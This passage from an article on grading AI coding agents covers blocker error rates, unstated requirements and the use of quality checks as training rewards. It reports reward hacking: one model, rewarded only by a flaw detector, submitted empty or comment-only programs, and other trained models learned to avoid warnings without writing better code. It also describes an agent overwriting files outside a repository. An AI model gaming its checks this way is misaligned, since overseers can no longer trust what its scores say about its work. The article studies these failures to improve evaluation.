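If a rubric has 12 blockers and each wrongly rejects 3% of good patches, only about 69% of good patches (0.97¹²) will pass all 12, assuming the errors are independent. An agent that wrote only good patches would therefore score about 69%. With four such blockers, it would score about 89%. To pass 95% of good patches with 12 blockers, each blocker could wrongly reject no more than about 0.4% of them.

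The blockers' errors may not be independent. Several blockers could wrongly reject the same unusual but valid design, and then fewer valid patches would be rejected in total. In the extreme case, all 12 blockers would wrongly reject the same 3% of valid patches, and the other 97% would pass.

A second check can recover many of the lost patches. If a blocker rejects only patches that fail two independent checks, and each check wrongly fails 3% of good patches, a good patch fails both only 0.09% of the time. About 99% of good patches would then survive 12 blockers. More bad patches would also pass, because two checks that each catch 90% of bad patches would both catch only 81%.

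A criterion should therefore block a patch only if the project would refuse any patch that failed it and the check very rarely fails good patches. The request from another customer qualifies, because the grader can run it and the right answer is clear. A limit on changed files or a model's opinion of readability usually doesn't, because such checks often penalise valid designs. A model judge's objection should block a patch only after a person or a test has confirmed it.

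### Requirements nobody wrote down

Suppose an agent is asked to build a small clone of git, the program that records a project's history, with a given list of commands. Its version supports every command, but it also lets a user commit and overwrite files outside the repository, which the instructions did not prohibit.

One view is that it is unfair to fail the agent for breaking a rule it was never given. A benchmark auditor might well call a test for the git fault too strict, as OpenAI's reviewers did with tests that enforced unstated details.

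The opposing view is that a competent engineer protects other people's files and data without being asked. If the task description spells out every constraint and side effect, the benchmark mainly measures how well an agent follows instructions, and a high score is poor evidence that the agent would protect files and data unprompted.

Both views are right about different requirements. Nobody could guess that the hidden tests for pylint needed a function called `get_annotation`, and no user would be harmed by another name. Overwriting files outside a repository can destroy someone's work, and a developer can foresee that from the task alone. A benchmark's builders can give the task and the repository to several engineers who haven't seen the tests and ask what they would require. If nearly all of them name a requirement, it is fair to fail an agent that misses it.

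There are also compromises:

- **Give the agent the project's guidelines**, as FrontierCode does. A rule such as "check that the user may access each record" tells the agent what the project cares about without identifying the place where it matters.
- **Report stated and unstated requirements separately.** An agent that meets 90% of the first and 40% of the second needs closer supervision than a single average of 65% would suggest.
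- **Let the agent ask.** A second model could play the manager, hold the extra requirements and reveal one only in answer to a relevant question. The difficulty is stopping it from giving away too much.

General advice may not be enough. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and reran some of the methods. When four models had one attempt at each task, an instruction naming the desired quality increased maintainability warnings by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. Security instructions have sometimes worked much better, as when Wu, Ge and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt and GPT-5.6 Sol improved. Running a benchmark with and without the guidelines would show how many failures occur because the agent wasn't told what was required.

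### When the verdict becomes a reward

A flaw in a check does more damage in training than in measurement. For example, a duplication check that finds only exact copies will miss the few patches that happen to rename variables in the copied code. If the check is used as a training reward, those patches get a higher reward than exact copies, so training can make them more common and the check less accurate.

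The combination rule also affects what a model learns in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all six attempts at the invoice task omit the ownership check, a blocker gives every one zero and the model learns nothing from them. A weighted sum gives the tidiest of the six an above-average reward, so training reinforces an insecure patch.

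When a group contains a patch that passes the tests, weights can at least guarantee that it outscores the failing ones. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 3 points for a patch that passes the benchmark's tests. The tests the agent writes itself can add up to 1.5 points or subtract 0.5, and good working habits can add another 0.6. The worst passing patch therefore earns 2.5 points and the best failing one 2.1. The researchers note that this guarantees the order of the rewards but doesn't determine which attempts beat the average, so the problem of six bad attempts remains.

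### What happened when researchers rewarded quality

Most of these experiments train models to write single programs, and far fewer train agents to edit whole repositories. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), has the clearest comparison of rewards. They trained the same model with a reward based on tests, on a static flaw detector, or on the average of the two. The table shows results for their 7-billion-parameter model on 85 database tasks where injection flaws are easy to introduce.

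| Reward in training | Passes the tests | No flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Average of both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone made the model better at the task, but its code was almost always insecure. The effect was much smaller on a broader set of security tasks, where the share of programs with no detected flaw fell from 39.0% to 34.8%. In early experiments on another dataset, rewarding only the detector's verdict led the model to submit empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no flaws.

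The perfect scores should be read with caution because the same detector supplied the reward and graded the result. Yao and colleagues tried security tests as the reward instead of the detector and found them less effective, but the detector also judged that comparison, which gave the model trained on it an advantage.

Other researchers have added reward terms to prevent empty answers. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) compares each program's length and structure with what the model wrote before training. This discourages the model from deleting the program to make it safe, but it could also discourage a good redesign.

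A quality term can also be weighted so heavily that a program that fails every test outscores one that passes them all. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) gave quality 50% of the reward, tests 30% and correct formatting 20%. The quality score is 1/(1 + *W*), where *W* is the weighted number of warnings and a medium-severity warning counts as 2.5. A well-formatted program with no warnings that fails every test therefore earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-severity warning earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5 = 0.64.

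The results were still encouraging for two of the three small models in the study. Adding the quality term to training raised test success from 57% to 69% for one model, barely changed it for another, and lowered it from 31% to 22% for the third. Human reviewers who didn't know which model had written which program preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 pairs. These pairs came from the model whose test success rose most, so they don't show what reviewers would think of the one that got worse.

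Kadam's results are less favourable. He trained two larger models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, with a reward for passing tests without triggering warnings from analysis tools. He compared each with its untrained version, allowing four attempts per task and choosing the best attempt by the same method.

- Maintainability warnings fell by about a third.
- Ratings by Kadam and a second engineer rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error of 0.26.
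- The share of programs with a security warning fell by 8 to 9 points, but the share that passed both functional and security tests showed no clear change.
- Test success showed no clear change on recent contest problems. On an older benchmark that models have probably seen in training, the larger model scored 88%, down from 96% for a single attempt before training.

The trained models had learned to avoid warnings, but there was little sign that their code was better by other measures. Kadam is the study's only author and rated the code himself, so someone else should repeat the comparison. But the same gap may exist undetected in many other studies, since only 15 of the 124 training studies in his review measured any aspect of quality beyond those they targeted.

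Two further experiments show that adding a term to the reward can have no effect or do harm. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases 40% of its reward on the security scanner Bandit, but every program in its pilot evaluation was free of warnings, and a term that is the same for every program can't steer training. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that simply rewarding speed raised scores on a speed-limited measure by 15% but lowered ordinary test success by 2% to 4%.

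There is little evidence for agents that work on whole repositories. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) used a rubric to select training examples. At each step a model judge picked the best of several actions, and only runs whose final patch passed the tests were kept. The trained agent resolved up to 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.6% when the examples were selected using tests alone. The rubric graded how the agent worked, including whether it followed a sensible workflow and avoided errors. It didn't cover dependencies, security or maintainability, and nobody independently reviewed the patches.

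Mohsin and colleagues rewarded an agent for writing tests that expose wrong patches, which is closer to rewarding patch quality. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success on issues kept out of training from 35.2% to 43.0%. Its tests also rejected 87.4% of a fixed set of wrong patches, up from 73.0%. Patches counted as wrong if they failed the benchmark's own tests, so this result also lacks an independent review. Raghavendra and colleagues left using their rubrics as a reward to future work and named reward exploitation as one of the challenges.

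Until there is better evidence, anyone who adds a quality check to the reward should reserve a different kind of check for evaluation. For example, a team that trains with a scanner could evaluate the trained model with requests from several users and blind review by maintainers. If only the scan results improve, the model has probably just learned to pass the scan.

### What a published score should disclose

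A single score can hide a large weakness. Kadam tested ten leading models on the security benchmark SusVibes, and each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. The verdict should therefore list results for function, security and quality side by side.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's builders did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would also include a second score for that part.

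Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without describing its contents or how they were checked. He also points out that OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-bench audits but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't simply leave out the broken ones.

An audit trail should also include the grader's error rates on patches whose quality is already known. The good patches should include several correct designs as well as the reference fix, and the bad ones should include working patches with faults like patch C's. Here is an invented example of a full disclosure:

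| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Passes the functional tests | 78% |
| Also passes the security tests | 41% |
| Clears every blocker | 38% |
| Average quality score of patches that clear the blockers | 81% |
| Known good patches wrongly rejected | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| Known bad patches wrongly accepted | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Tasks with an unstated requirement | 30, of which the agent met 11 |
| Audit | 420 of 500 tasks have no known fault; 40% clear every blocker on these |

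The error rates let a reader correct the score. Rearranging the earlier formula for a reported score *s*, with *f* as the false-fail rate and *a* as the false-pass rate, gives the share of patches that are really good:

*q* = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *f* − *a*).

In the example this gives (0.38 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.06) = 36%, slightly below the reported 38%. The correction works only if the known patches resemble the agent's own. It also requires both error rates, because the share of accepted patches that are good depends on the mix of good and bad patches being tested. In Mohsin and colleagues' study, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of wrong patches, but only 41.7% of the patches they accepted were right, which implies that most of the patches in the set were wrong.

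The combined verdict's errors are easier to measure than each blocker's. If a grader accepts all of *n* representative good patches, its true rate of false fails is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. If it accepts all 60 in a sample of 60, the whole rubric rejects fewer than 5% of good patches at that confidence level. Testing 12 blockers separately, with a limit of 0.4% each, would take about 700 good patches.

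A company that keeps its benchmark tasks secret can still publish the benchmark's error rates, the number of tasks it removed and the kinds of unstated requirements the grading enforces. Outside reviewers could check this information under a confidentiality agreement, so readers wouldn't have to rely on the company's word.
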